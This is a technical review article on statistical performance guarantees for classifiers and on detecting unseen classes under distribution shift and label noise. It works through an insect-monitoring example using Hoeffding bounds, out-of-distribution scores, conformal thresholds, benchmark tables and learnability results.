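# Guaranteeing classifier performance under unseen classes, domain shift and noisy labels

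## What a performance guarantee promises and how deployment breaks it

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. An algorithm builds this function from labelled examples, and a developer then counts its mistakes on further labelled examples before anyone relies on it. A performance guarantee uses that count to make a statement about how the classifier will perform on new inputs. The statement has a stated chance of being wrong and assumes that the data meet certain conditions. The statistics behind such guarantees is decades old and well understood. The weak part is the conditions, because a classifier in use often receives kinds of input that its training data lacked, or familiar kinds in new proportions, and the people who label test data make mistakes.

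*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that recognises certain categories of insect in freshwater samples so that scientists can detect environmental change. We use this example throughout. Samples usually include some species that were not in the training data. A classifier that cannot flag these specimens assigns each one to a species on its list, and the scientists draw a wrong conclusion. Unseen classes also appear in real monitoring data. *AquaMonitor* (Impiö, Rehsen and colleagues, 2025) contains images of 43,189 aquatic invertebrates that a Finnish monitoring programme collected from lakes in 2021 and 2022. Of the 109 classes in the 2022 collection, 24 were absent from the 2021 collection, but these accounted for only 72 specimens.

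### The held-out test and its margin of error

A classifier h takes an input x (here a photograph) and predicts its class, and y is the correct class. A distribution D determines how often each pair (x, y) occurs. The error rate of h, also called its risk R, is the probability that h(x) differs from y for a pair drawn from D. We can't observe R because D is unknown, but we can measure the empirical error, which is the share of mistakes h makes on n labelled examples.

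The source distribution generates the labelled training data, and the target distribution generates the data the classifier receives at deployment. The classifier has a separate risk on each. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) defines both risks with a label that may be random even when the input is fixed, which allows for ambiguous photographs and labelling mistakes.

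Inferring the risk from the empirical error requires independent, identically distributed (i.i.d.) data, meaning that every test example comes from the same distribution D and no example carries information about another. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) calls independent draws from D the framework's only unverifiable assumption and adds that the strength of every result depends on it.

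The derivation is short. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the classifier errs on the i-th test example and 0 if it does not. For a fixed classifier and i.i.d. examples, the Zᵢ are independent, their mean is R, and their average is the empirical error R̂. Hoeffding's inequality of 1963, which *AutoSpec* (2024) states in full, limits how often the average of n such variables strays from the mean:

$$P\big(|\hat R - R| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

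Set the right-hand side equal to δ, the accepted chance of failure, and solve for the margin:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε = √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136. If the classifier misidentifies 500 of 10,000 fresh specimens, its true error therefore lies between 3.6% and 6.4% with 95% confidence. This margin doesn't depend on the number of species or the classifier's architecture. It shrinks only with the square root of n, so 100 specimens give a margin of ±13.6 points, and reducing it to ±0.5 points takes about 74,000.

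Hoeffding's inequality is convenient but loose, so Langford recommends using the exact binomial distribution instead. For 38 mistakes in 100 examples at 90% confidence, the exact interval is 30% to 47%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 26% to 50%. The difference grows as classifiers get better. After zero mistakes in 10,000 examples, the 95% confidence upper bound on the error is 0.03% with the binomial method and 1.2% with the one-sided Hoeffding formula. Langford also warns against the common practice of reporting the mean plus or minus two standard deviations, because that interval has zero width when the classifier makes no mistakes on the test.

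The bound guarantees performance in deployment only if the test examples are fresh, they come from the target distribution, their labels are correct, and the list of classes is complete. Strictly, the last three conditions reduce to one, that the test pairs follow the target distribution with true labels. They are still worth separating because they fail for different reasons and need different remedies.

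### Fresh examples

The derivation treats h as fixed before anyone draws the test examples. Training data violate this assumption because the training algorithm selects the classifier after it has the dataset. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains that only a small fraction of possible datasets give a misleading error count for any one classifier, but the algorithm may well select a classifier for which this very dataset is misleading. A guarantee from training data therefore has to hold for all candidate classifiers at once, which *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) contrasts with the much easier bound for a single classifier. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) gives a bound that holds for all linear classifiers at once. With 20 input features, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it adds about 37 percentage points to the measured error, whereas the one-sided Hoeffding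 bound for a fixed classifier adds 1.2.

One way to keep examples fresh is to collect them after training and not change the model afterwards, as *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) assumes. A laboratory can do this with next month's catch, but the examples in a public benchmark may be in a large model's training data, because developers train these models on much of the internet.

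Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what an evaluator can still learn from a test set that the developer may have trained on. The evaluator has only the labelled test examples and the model's outputs on them. Two models can both answer correctly on every test input even if one is right everywhere else and the other is wrong everywhere else. Because their test outputs are identical, the evaluator must give both the same accuracy estimate, and for at least one of them that estimate is off by at least half the probability that lies outside the test inputs. Accurate evaluation is therefore possible only if a small set of inputs carries nearly all the probability. Photographs of insects don't meet this condition, because they practically never repeat, but questions to a transit agency's chatbot may come close, since riders ask about the price of a monthly pass again and again.

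Even where the inputs do repeat, evaluation of this kind needs far more data. If there are two classes and only 1,000 inputs can occur, Talwar's sufficient sample size for a margin of three percentage points at 95% confidence is about 15 million examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,050 fresh examples are enough for the same guarantee. The impossibility argument assumes a worst-case developer, and Talwar leaves open whether some checkable restriction on developers would weaken it. Old benchmarks may also remain useful for ranking models. Talwar cites image-recognition experiments in which accuracy fell on fresh samples but the order of the models stayed largely the same. The theory assumes a fixed distribution, so it does not apply to distribution shift.

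### Five ways to break the other premises

The percentages in the insect examples below are invented for illustration.

**Unseen classes.** When a new mosquito species reaches the lake, the classifier's list of classes is no longer complete. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) formalizes this as one class that occurs only in the test data, while the distribution of inputs within each known class stays the same. The classifier has no label for the new species, so it misclassifies every specimen of that species. If unseen classes make up a share π of deployment inputs and the error on the known classes stays at R₀, the deployment error is (1 − π)R₀ + π. With π = 10%, an error of 5% rises to 14.5%.

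Under **covariate shift**, some inputs become more or less common, so the test examples no longer come from the target distribution, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. In the insect laboratory, a technician replaces the lamp and most photographs come out brighter, though the right answer for each is unchanged. Suppose the classifier errs on 2% of ordinary photographs and 20% of bright ones. If bright photographs made up 5% of the test data, the measured error was 2.9%. Once they make up 60% of the photographs in deployment, the error is 12.8%.

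**Label shift.** The classes change in frequency, but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. Suppose a classifier is tested on a river catch that is one-tenth stoneflies and nine-tenths midges. It errs on 30% of the stoneflies and 2% of the midges, so its overall error is 4.8%. The river then recovers from pollution, and stoneflies rise to half the catch. The insects look the same as before and the error rate on each class is unchanged, but the overall error climbs to 16% because the test result was weighted by the old class proportions. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) records that label shift is also called prior probability shift and target shift.

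Covariate shift and label shift are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. If a photograph always determines the species, a change in species frequencies leaves both P(x | y) and P(y | x) intact, so both definitions apply. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes this overlap by reserving "covariate shift" for cases where P(x | y) changes. Under the assumptions in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, data alone cannot distinguish the two. A laboratory then has to argue from biology and knowledge of its equipment which shift it faces.

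**Concept shift** occurs when the correct label for the same input changes. For example, taxonomists may decide that a lake population long classified as one known species belongs to another. The old test labels are then out of date, but inspecting unlabelled photographs could not reveal this, because the photographs and their proportions are the same as before. The classifier now misidentifies every specimen from that population that it used to get right. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) uses a broader definition that also includes cases where the class proportions and the characteristics of each class change together, and finds no reason to think such cases are rare.

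**Label noise.** Recorded labels differ from the true ones. Suppose a technician mislabels 3% of the test specimens, for example by recording a mayfly as a look-alike species. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but it now bounds the rate at which the classifier disagrees with the technician. That rate can differ from the true error by up to three percentage points, so a true error of 5% could be measured as anything from 2% to 8%. More test data will not close this gap, but a correction is possible if the flip rates are known. There is a real risk that the measured rate understates the true error if the same technician labelled the training data, because the classifier may have learned the same mistakes.

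AquaMonitor indicates how much accuracy can drop in real monitoring. An ensemble of models reached 98.8% accuracy on an easy version of the task, which pooled both years and kept only the 42 classes with at least 50 specimens. An ensemble trained on the 2021 specimens and tested on those from 2022 reached 88.2% on the 85 classes common to both years. The easy test used 8,433 specimens, which gives a Hoeffding margin of about 1.5 points, so sampling error cannot explain the 10.6-point gap. However, the gap does not measure the effect of shift alone, because the harder test also included rare classes that the easy one left out.

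In the same dataset, n is easy to overstate. The imaging device took an average of 63 photographs of each specimen, and photographs of the same insect are not independent. Counting the 543,054 test photographs as separate examples would shrink the margin from 1.5 points to 0.2 without adding any information about other insects.

### What "with probability 95%" refers to

Researchers attach the figure 95% to several quite different promises, and much confusion comes from reading one as another.

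The bound derived above is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, with a margin ε and a failure chance δ. Only the draw of the data is random; the true error is a fixed, unknown number. The 95% confidence therefore describes the method. If many laboratories each drew 10,000 specimens and tested the same classifier, at least 95% of their intervals would, in the long run, contain its true error. A single laboratory's interval is either right or wrong, and the laboratory cannot tell which. A PAC guarantee can also bound quantities other than an error rate. Liu and colleagues seek one for the detection rate, the share of unseen-class insects that set off an alarm. Such a guarantee might state, with 95% confidence over the draw of the data, that the system catches at least 95% of those insects.

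A prediction set lists several candidate species for a specimen instead of naming one, and its coverage is the probability that the list contains the true species. The 95% is an average over random draws of both the new specimen and the calibration set, the held-out examples used to set how long the lists are. A laboratory with an unlucky calibration set may therefore get only 92% coverage across all its later specimens. The lists can also miss a rare species half the time even when average coverage is 95%.

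This promise requires only that the examples be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. I.i.d. examples are always exchangeable, but exchangeable examples need not be i.i.d. If a technician picks specimens blindly from a jar of 500 without putting them back, the picks are dependent because each one changes what is left in the jar, but every order is equally likely. Suppose we score 19 calibration specimens and one new specimen by how badly the classifier's output fits each one's true species. By exchangeability, the new specimen is no more likely than any other to have the worst score of the 20, so its score exceeds all the others with probability at most 1/20. This is the source of the 95%. The argument fails if the calibration specimens date from September and the new one from October, or if the 19 are photographs of a single insect and the new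 photograph shows another.

Some procedures examine the data and then either issue a performance certificate or refuse to. For such a procedure, 95% confidence means that, over random draws of the data, it has a 95% chance of not issuing a false certificate, with refusals counted as successes. A procedure that refuses 94 times in 100 and issues six certificates, five of them false, meets this standard, and so does one that always refuses. To be useful, the procedure must therefore also be guaranteed to issue a certificate when conditions are good. Talwar's stronger notion of evaluation has two similar requirements. The estimate must be a valid upper bound on the error for any distribution, up to a small margin, and it must be close to the true error when the distribution is concentrated on few inputs. Some classifiers also refuse individual inputs when their confidence is low. Liu and colleagues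 point out that this does not by itself protect against unseen classes, because it is easy to construct cases where such a classifier is confidently wrong about a species missing from its training data.

The last kind of evidence is an empirical estimate without proof, such as the 88.2% from AquaMonitor. Impiö and colleagues give error bars of two standard deviations, roughly a 95% interval, which they computed by resampling the test set. These error bars reflect only the chance selection of specimens for that test set, so they do not extend to 2023 or to other lakes. A classifier's 95% confidence score for one photograph is weaker still, since it does not refer to any repeated draw until somebody checks how often such predictions are correct. For unseen classes, empirical evidence was long the only kind available. In 2018, Liu and colleagues knew of no method that guaranteed a detection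 rate under general assumptions, and of few experiments that even reported a detection rate.

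## Scoring and rejecting inputs from unseen classes

Most detectors of unseen classes compute a score s(x) for each input and reject the input when the score falls below a threshold. In the formulas below, a higher score always means that the input looks more like the known classes. A proof bounds the false alarms (rejected inputs from known classes) that a threshold can cause, but the evidence for any particular score comes from experiments, and their results depend heavily on which unseen classes the experimenters chose.

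### Why a softmax classifier always names a known class

The last layer of a neural classifier computes one number for each of the K known classes, the logit f_k(x). The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The classifier's probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so it gives a species name to a mosquito from an unseen species, a pebble or an empty tray. *Managing the unknown* (2023), a survey of open-set recognition (classification in which unseen classes may appear), describes such classifiers as assigning the entire feature space to the known classes.

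The softmax probabilities can also stay concentrated on one class when the input is strange. The logits are a linear function of the features, the vector z that the network's second-to-last layer computes from the photograph. If a strange object produces a vector that points the same way as a typical mayfly's but is ten times as long, the gap between the mayfly logit and the others grows roughly tenfold, and the softmax probability of "mayfly" approaches 1.

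In 2013 Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, formalized the danger of accepting inputs far from the training data. Let f(x) = 1 wherever a recognizer accepts x as the class of interest, and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the accepted part of "open space", the region far from known examples, and let S_O be a large ball that contains O and all training examples of the class. The open-space risk is the fraction of the accepted volume that lies in open space:

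$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Suppose the features have two dimensions, the ball has radius 10, and the mayflies in the training data fill a disc of radius 1. A linear classifier that labels half the ball as mayfly accepts an area of 50π, but only π of that is near any mayfly, so its open-space risk is 98%. Shrinking the accepted region to a disc of radius 2 around the mayflies lowers the risk to 75%. Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as minimizing R_O(f) plus a weighted error on the training data. The error term is needed because a recognizer that only shrank its region would start rejecting real mayflies.

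Open-space risk is a ratio of volumes, so it does not give the probability of accepting an unseen species. New species may cluster just beside a known one, where there is hardly any open space. The ratio also depends on the number of features. With ten dimensions instead of two, the recognizer with radius 2 has an open-space risk of 99.9%. Scheirer and colleagues present the formula as only one theoretical possibility, and according to *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), the difficulty is defining O in a way that makes the risk computable. Open-space risk explains why a detector should limit how far each class extends, but it does not guarantee performance.

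### Scores from a trained classifier

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability:

$$s(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

It assumes that the classifier will hesitate over an unfamiliar insect. One weakness is that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. Logits of (6, 1, 1) and (2, −3, −3) both give a maximum probability of 98.7%, although the second input activated every class less strongly. The energy score keeps that information. In its simplest form, the energy is minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, and its negative serves as the score:

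$$s(x) = -E(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

This gives 6.01 for the first input and 2.01 for the second, so a threshold of 4 would reject only the second.

Distance scores ignore the logits and compare the features with those of the training data. The Mahalanobis score uses the mean μ_k of the training features in each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features vary and how they vary together:

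$$s(x) = -\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in a direction where known specimens barely differ. The method treats each class as one elliptical cloud, which is a poor description of a species whose larvae and adults look nothing alike. The nearest-neighbour score avoids that assumption. It finds the m-th closest training example in feature space, usually after scaling all feature vectors to length one, and takes the negative distance to it:

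$$s(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(m)} \rVert$$

OpenMax, which *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) introduced, changes the softmax itself. The paper observes that even a thresholded softmax fails the formal definition of open-set recognition. OpenMax first computes the mean logit vector of each class from correctly classified training examples. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances between those examples and their class mean. For a new input at distance d_k from the mean of class k, the fitted curve F_k(d_k) estimates how extreme that distance is:

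$$F_k(d_k) = 1 - \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{d_k-\tau_k}{b_k}\right)^{c_k}\right] \quad \text{for } d_k > \tau_k$$

Here τ_k, b_k and c_k are the fitted location, scale and shape. OpenMax moves part of each leading logit to an additional class 0, "unknown":

$$\hat f_k = f_k\,(1 - w_kF_k(d_k)), \qquad \hat f_0 = \sum_k f_k\,w_kF_k(d_k)$$

The weight w_k is 1 for the class with the highest logit and falls to zero down the ranking. A softmax over all K + 1 values then gives the probability of "unknown", and the system rejects the input if that probability is the largest or if no known class is probable enough. The Weibull fit uses only the known classes, so this probability does not estimate how often unseen species occur.

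### Scores that use outside data

Outlier exposure retrains the classifier with auxiliary images D_out that belong to none of the known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the objective as the usual cross-entropy loss ℓ on labelled data plus a penalty that is lowest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the outliers:

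$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x),y) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\right]$$

The weight β sets how much the outliers influence training. After training, a developer can use any of the earlier scores, the simplest of which is the maximum softmax probability. The laboratory could supply photographs of debris and of insects from other regions, but it would have to guess which outliers resemble the species that will arrive.

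Vision-language models such as CLIP map images and texts to vectors in a common space, so that a photograph lies close to a description of it. A common score compares the image vector v with texts t_k that name the known classes and with "negative" texts u_j that name other things:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{\cos(v,t_k)/T}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(v,t_k)/T} + \sum_j e^{\cos(v,u_j)/T}}$$

The temperature T controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the score. Such a detector needs no photographs of unseen classes, but it needs negative texts that match them. It also draws on far more knowledge than the laboratory's own data provides, since the model's original training data may have included the "unseen" species.

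### Setting the threshold by rank

None of these scores comes with a natural cutoff. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show how to set one with a provable limit on false alarms, whatever the score. The laboratory holds out n known-class specimens that played no part in training or in constructing the score. It scores them and gives each new specimen the p-value

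$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \le s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

If there are no ties, exchangeability makes the score of a new known-class specimen equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, so u is equally likely to be any of 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1. Ties can only increase u, so P(u ≤ a) ≤ a in either case. With n = 999 and a = 5%, the laboratory raises an alarm when at most 49 calibration scores are at or below the new one, and the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

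That 5% is an average over calibration sets, like the coverage of a prediction set. If many laboratories each collected their own 999 specimens, nearly half would have a long-run false-alarm rate above 5%, and one in twenty would exceed about 6.2%. Bates and colleagues therefore also construct p-values that, with probability 1 − δ over the calibration set, are valid at every alarm level at once. For a single level fixed in advance, a binomial calculation is enough. Placing the cutoff at the 39th-lowest of the 999 scores instead of the 50th keeps the rate below 5% with 95% confidence, but it also lets more unseen species through.

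The proof uses only the scores of known-class specimens, so it does not bound the detection rate. A score that ignores the photograph and returns a random number still satisfies the false-alarm guarantee, but the resulting detector catches only 5% of unseen-class specimens. If the classifier is more confident about a new species than about the familiar ones, the detection rate can be zero. Controlling missed detections requires some information about the unseen classes, which unlabelled deployment data can supply. The false-alarm guarantee also no longer holds if known specimens change, for example when a new lamp lowers their scores.

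### Detection metrics and the base rate

Researchers usually summarize a detector with AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. AUROC equals the probability that a random known-class input scores higher than a random unseen-class input, with ties counting one half. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those with false-alarm rates too high for any laboratory to accept.

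The other common metric, FPR95, has two definitions. If unseen classes count as positive, it is the share of known-class inputs that the detector rejects at the threshold where it rejects 95% of unseen-class inputs. *AOE* (2026) counts known classes as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of unseen-class inputs that the detector accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of known-class inputs. These thresholds are different points on the ROC curve, so the same detector could have an FPR95 of 20% under the first definition and 60% under the second. AUROC is the same whichever classes count as positive.

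Neither metric involves π, the share of deployment inputs from unseen classes, yet π largely determines whether an alarm is worth investigating. Take 10,000 specimens with π = 1%, and a detector with 95% detection and 20% false alarms. It flags 95 of the 100 unseen-class specimens and 1,980 of the 9,900 known ones. Only 95 of the 2,075 alarms, or 4.6%, are real:

$$\frac{\pi \cdot 0.95}{\pi \cdot 0.95 + (1-\pi)\cdot 0.20} = \frac{0.0095}{0.2075} \approx 0.046$$

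At π = 50%, 83% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Open-set recognition usually uses such balanced tests, according to *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023). At π = 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1%, with no drop in the detection rate, for half the alarms to be correct.

A laboratory can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m test specimens and flags the k smallest, where k is the largest number for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m. The p-values depend on one another because they share a calibration set, but Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below q. This guarantee is again an average, whereas *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions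 in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the actual share of false alarms in a given batch. A procedure that flags nothing can satisfy both guarantees. To flag 100 of 10,000 specimens at q = 10%, Benjamini–Hochberg needs 100 p-values of 0.001 or less. With 999 calibration specimens, each of those 100 must score below all 999.

### Benchmark results for near and far classes

Most benchmark studies follow the protocol of *OpenOOD* (2022). Its "near" test sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while its "far" sets also come from a visibly different domain. For an insect classifier, a photo of a mayfly missing from the training classes but taken with the same device would be near, and a photo of a street sign would be far. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) notes that most earlier test sets were far, so older results mostly concern the easier problem.

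Recent results for vision-language models show that the difference can be large. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a CLIP-based detector on known classes from ImageNet-1K (1,000 kinds of object), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small images in 10 and 100 classes). NINCO is a near test set for ImageNet, Textures contains surface patterns, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Known classes | Near test set | AUROC (%) | Far test set | AUROC (%) |
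|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| ImageNet-1K | NINCO | 84.16 | Textures | 96.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 84.19 | MNIST | 99.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.81 | MNIST | 100.00 |

An average over near and far sets would hide the weakness that matters most to the insect laboratory. For older scores on a standard ResNet-50 network, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) tabulates AUROC on three far sets for ImageNet-1K:

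| Score | iNaturalist (%) | Textures (%) | OpenImage-O (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum softmax | 88.4 | 82.4 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 90.6 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 89.5 |
| OpenMax | 92.1 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 89.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 63.7 | 89.8 | 69.3 | 74.3 |

The Mahalanobis score is the best of the four on Textures but by far the worst on iNaturalist, whose test images here show only plants. Textures alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a detector. Good results on far sets don't guarantee good results on near sets either. In *RankOOD* (2025), G-ODIN leads on the far sets for CIFAR-100 but comes last on the near sets for every training dataset. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports large gains for its method on far sets, especially Textures, but a consistent loss on SSB-hard, a near set for ImageNet. Near sets are not always harder,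 though. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, one detector in the same paper has an AUROC of 78% and 82% on the two near sets and between 76% and 79% on the four far ones.

A detector's performance also depends on how the classifier was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models that differed only in their training on ImageNet. They used eight test sets in four categories: near, far, very simple images such as digits, and synthetic images. The category explained 34% of the variance in AUROC, and the pairing of detector and model explained another 21%, more than either did alone. Detection improved as classification accuracy rose to 76.2%, the standard model's accuracy, and then declined slightly, because some techniques that raise accuracy also compress the features detectors rely on. A developer who retrains a classifier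 for better accuracy therefore has to test the detector again. Noisy training labels can also damage detectors.

Krumpl and colleagues also found that the maximum softmax probability partly detects difficult inputs rather than new ones. It separated unseen classes from correctly classified known images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified known images with an AUROC of only 67.7%. The AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score fell much less, from 89.1% to 84.0%. These figures may overstate the detectors' performance, because the study tuned the detectors that had adjustable settings on a validation set that included inputs from outside the known classes.

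### Whether the features register novelty at all

Every score that uses only a trained classifier depends on what the classifier's features contain, and training doesn't reward the network for keeping information that is irrelevant to separating the known classes. A network that tells mayflies from midges by their tails may never encode the wing pattern that marks a new species. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the whole approach misconceived. Features show whether an input is atypical for the classifier, and logits show whether the classifier is uncertain among the known labels, but neither property is the same as coming from an unseen class.

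A small network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks produced nearly the same features for dogs as for cats, so the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Logit scores can both reject known classes and accept unseen ones. ImageNet photographs that contain several objects make a classifier uncertain even though they belong to the training distribution, and logit scores could hardly distinguish them from unseen classes (AUROC about 60%). Across 14 models trained on ImageNet-1K, logit scores accepted on average more than 60% of unseen-class inputs at a threshold that accepted 95% of known ones. If 1% of inputs came from unseen classes (π = 1%), fewer than 8% of the inputs such a detector rejected would belong to unseen classes.

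Backgrounds can mislead a detector in the same way. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a classifier to separate waterbirds from landbirds, with 70% of each group shown in its usual habitat. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known-class images, the Mahalanobis score accepted under 1% of unrelated images but 69% of landscapes without birds. An insect laboratory that photographs all its specimens in the same tray runs a similar risk.

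Detectors nevertheless work fairly well on many test sets, and Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis (2022) offers an explanation. As *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) summarizes it, networks recognize unknown objects mainly by the absence of familiar features, not by the presence of new ones. The paper's experiments fit the hypothesis, since detection became harder when the unknown images kept more of the familiar features. The hypothesis explains why far classes are often easy to detect. It also predicts that a detector will miss a new species that has all the familiar features plus one new one.

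Some researchers answer the objection by supplying the missing information from outside. In tests by Li and colleagues, outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of unseen classes, though not on MNIST, and reduced accuracy on known classes under covariate shift by more than 10%. Training an "unknown" class on cups and skyscrapers helped with bottles and cans but failed on hamsters and mice, which resembled porcupines, one of the known classes. Larger models with broader training did better, but the largest, trained on internet-scale data, still fell short by more than 5% of AUROC on a difficult near set.

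That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Li and colleagues call the error irreducible on the basis that a linear classifier trained on the features of both known and unseen inputs could not remove it. A nonlinear detector might separate the same features better, and a detector that reads earlier layers can use information that the last features may lack. Gram, which reads earlier layers, performed almost identically on correctly classified and misclassified images in the study by Krumpl and colleagues, and it remained among the strongest detectors across the 56 models.

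Other researchers try to recover information that the classifier ignores. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) treats the parts of an input that familiar features cannot explain as evidence of novelty, and reports fewer missed anomalies. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to small weights in the last layer, which suppress features that could reveal an unseen class. Its score combines the features before and after this suppression, and outperformed earlier methods on several architectures. These results are evidence against the claim that a classifier's features are useless for detection. However, if no layer has encoded the difference between the new species and a known one, no score can distinguish them. Learnability theorems specify which assumptions about the unseen classes would rule this case out.

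## When unseen classes can be detected from training data alone

A detector trained only on known classes has no example of what it must find. Whether it can succeed depends on which unseen classes might turn up, so any theorem about detection has to specify the possibilities first. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, do this with a domain space, the set of all pairs of known and unseen distributions that the learner might face. The learner chooses a classifier h from a hypothesis space H, and h assigns each input either to one of the K known classes or to an extra class, "unseen". Its overall risk is

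$$R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\,R_{\text{kn}}(h) + \pi\,R_{\text{un}}(h)$$

R_kn is the error rate on known-class inputs, including false alarms, and R_un is the share of unseen-class inputs that h accepts as known. The learner receives a sample S of n labelled known-class examples. It knows neither the unseen distribution nor π. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if some algorithm A satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_\pi(A(S)) - \inf_{h\in H} R_\pi(h)\Big] \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n)\to 0$$

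for every pair in the domain space and every π. The same ε(n) has to hold for all of them. In ordinary supervised learning such guarantees can hold for every data distribution at once. In detection they cannot, for two separate reasons.

### Overlap between known and unseen classes

The sample S contains only known-class examples, so it carries no information about π. The learner therefore needs one classifier that is nearly the best in H at every π, from almost no unseen insects to almost nothing else. That is possible only if the same classifier nearly minimizes both parts of the risk, which Fang and colleagues express as a "linear condition":

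$$\inf_{h\in H} R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\inf_{h\in H} R_{\text{kn}}(h) + \pi\inf_{h\in H} R_{\text{un}}(h)$$

This condition fails when known and unseen classes overlap. Suppose the wing lengths of a known mayfly species are evenly distributed between 5 and 10 mm, and those of a new species between 9 and 14 mm. Accepting every insect makes R_kn zero and rejecting every insect makes R_un zero, so the right-hand side is zero. But no rule based on wing length can make both risks zero, because a fifth of each species lies between 9 and 10 mm. If π is 10%, accepting insects in that range gives a risk of 2% and rejecting them gives 18%. If π is 90%, the risks are reversed. The learner has to choose without knowing π, and more training examples won't help it choose.

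Fang and colleagues prove that if the domain space contains every possible pair, detection is unlearnable for any hypothesis space that contains at least two different accept/reject rules. Replacing risk with AUROC removes π from the problem but gives a similar result. Suppose one new species overlaps with the shortest mayflies and another with the longest. The best ranking against the first species puts long mayflies above short ones, and the best ranking against the second does the reverse. The learner can't tell which ranking to use because it doesn't know which species will arrive.

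### Gaps in a finite sample

Suppose instead that the distributions of known and unseen classes have disjoint supports, meaning roughly that no input can come from both a known and an unseen class. A perfect detector then exists, but the learner may still be unable to find it.

Suppose a measurement has 1,000 possible values. An unseen species occupies one value, picked at random, and the known specimens are spread evenly over the other 999. After 100 known specimens, at least 900 values are still empty, and nothing in the sample distinguishes the unseen species' value from the rest. A detector that accepts every empty value as known always misses the unseen species, while one that rejects them all raises a false alarm on about 90% of later known specimens. Accepting a random half of the empty values gives a 50% chance of missing the species and a false alarm on about 45% of later known specimens.

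More data solves this small problem. After 5,000 specimens, nearly every known value has appeared, and rejecting values that haven't appeared causes only about 0.7% false alarms. But if there were a million possible values, more than 99% of them would not appear in 5,000 specimens. If the measurement is continuous, an unseen species can always occupy a gap too narrow for the sample to reveal.

Fang and colleagues prove a version of this for any hypothesis space H with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in H can split into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is normally enough for supervised learning, but detection remains unlearnable, even with disjoint supports, if for every input H contains a classifier that rejects it, and if there is no upper limit on how many inputs a classifier in H can accept.

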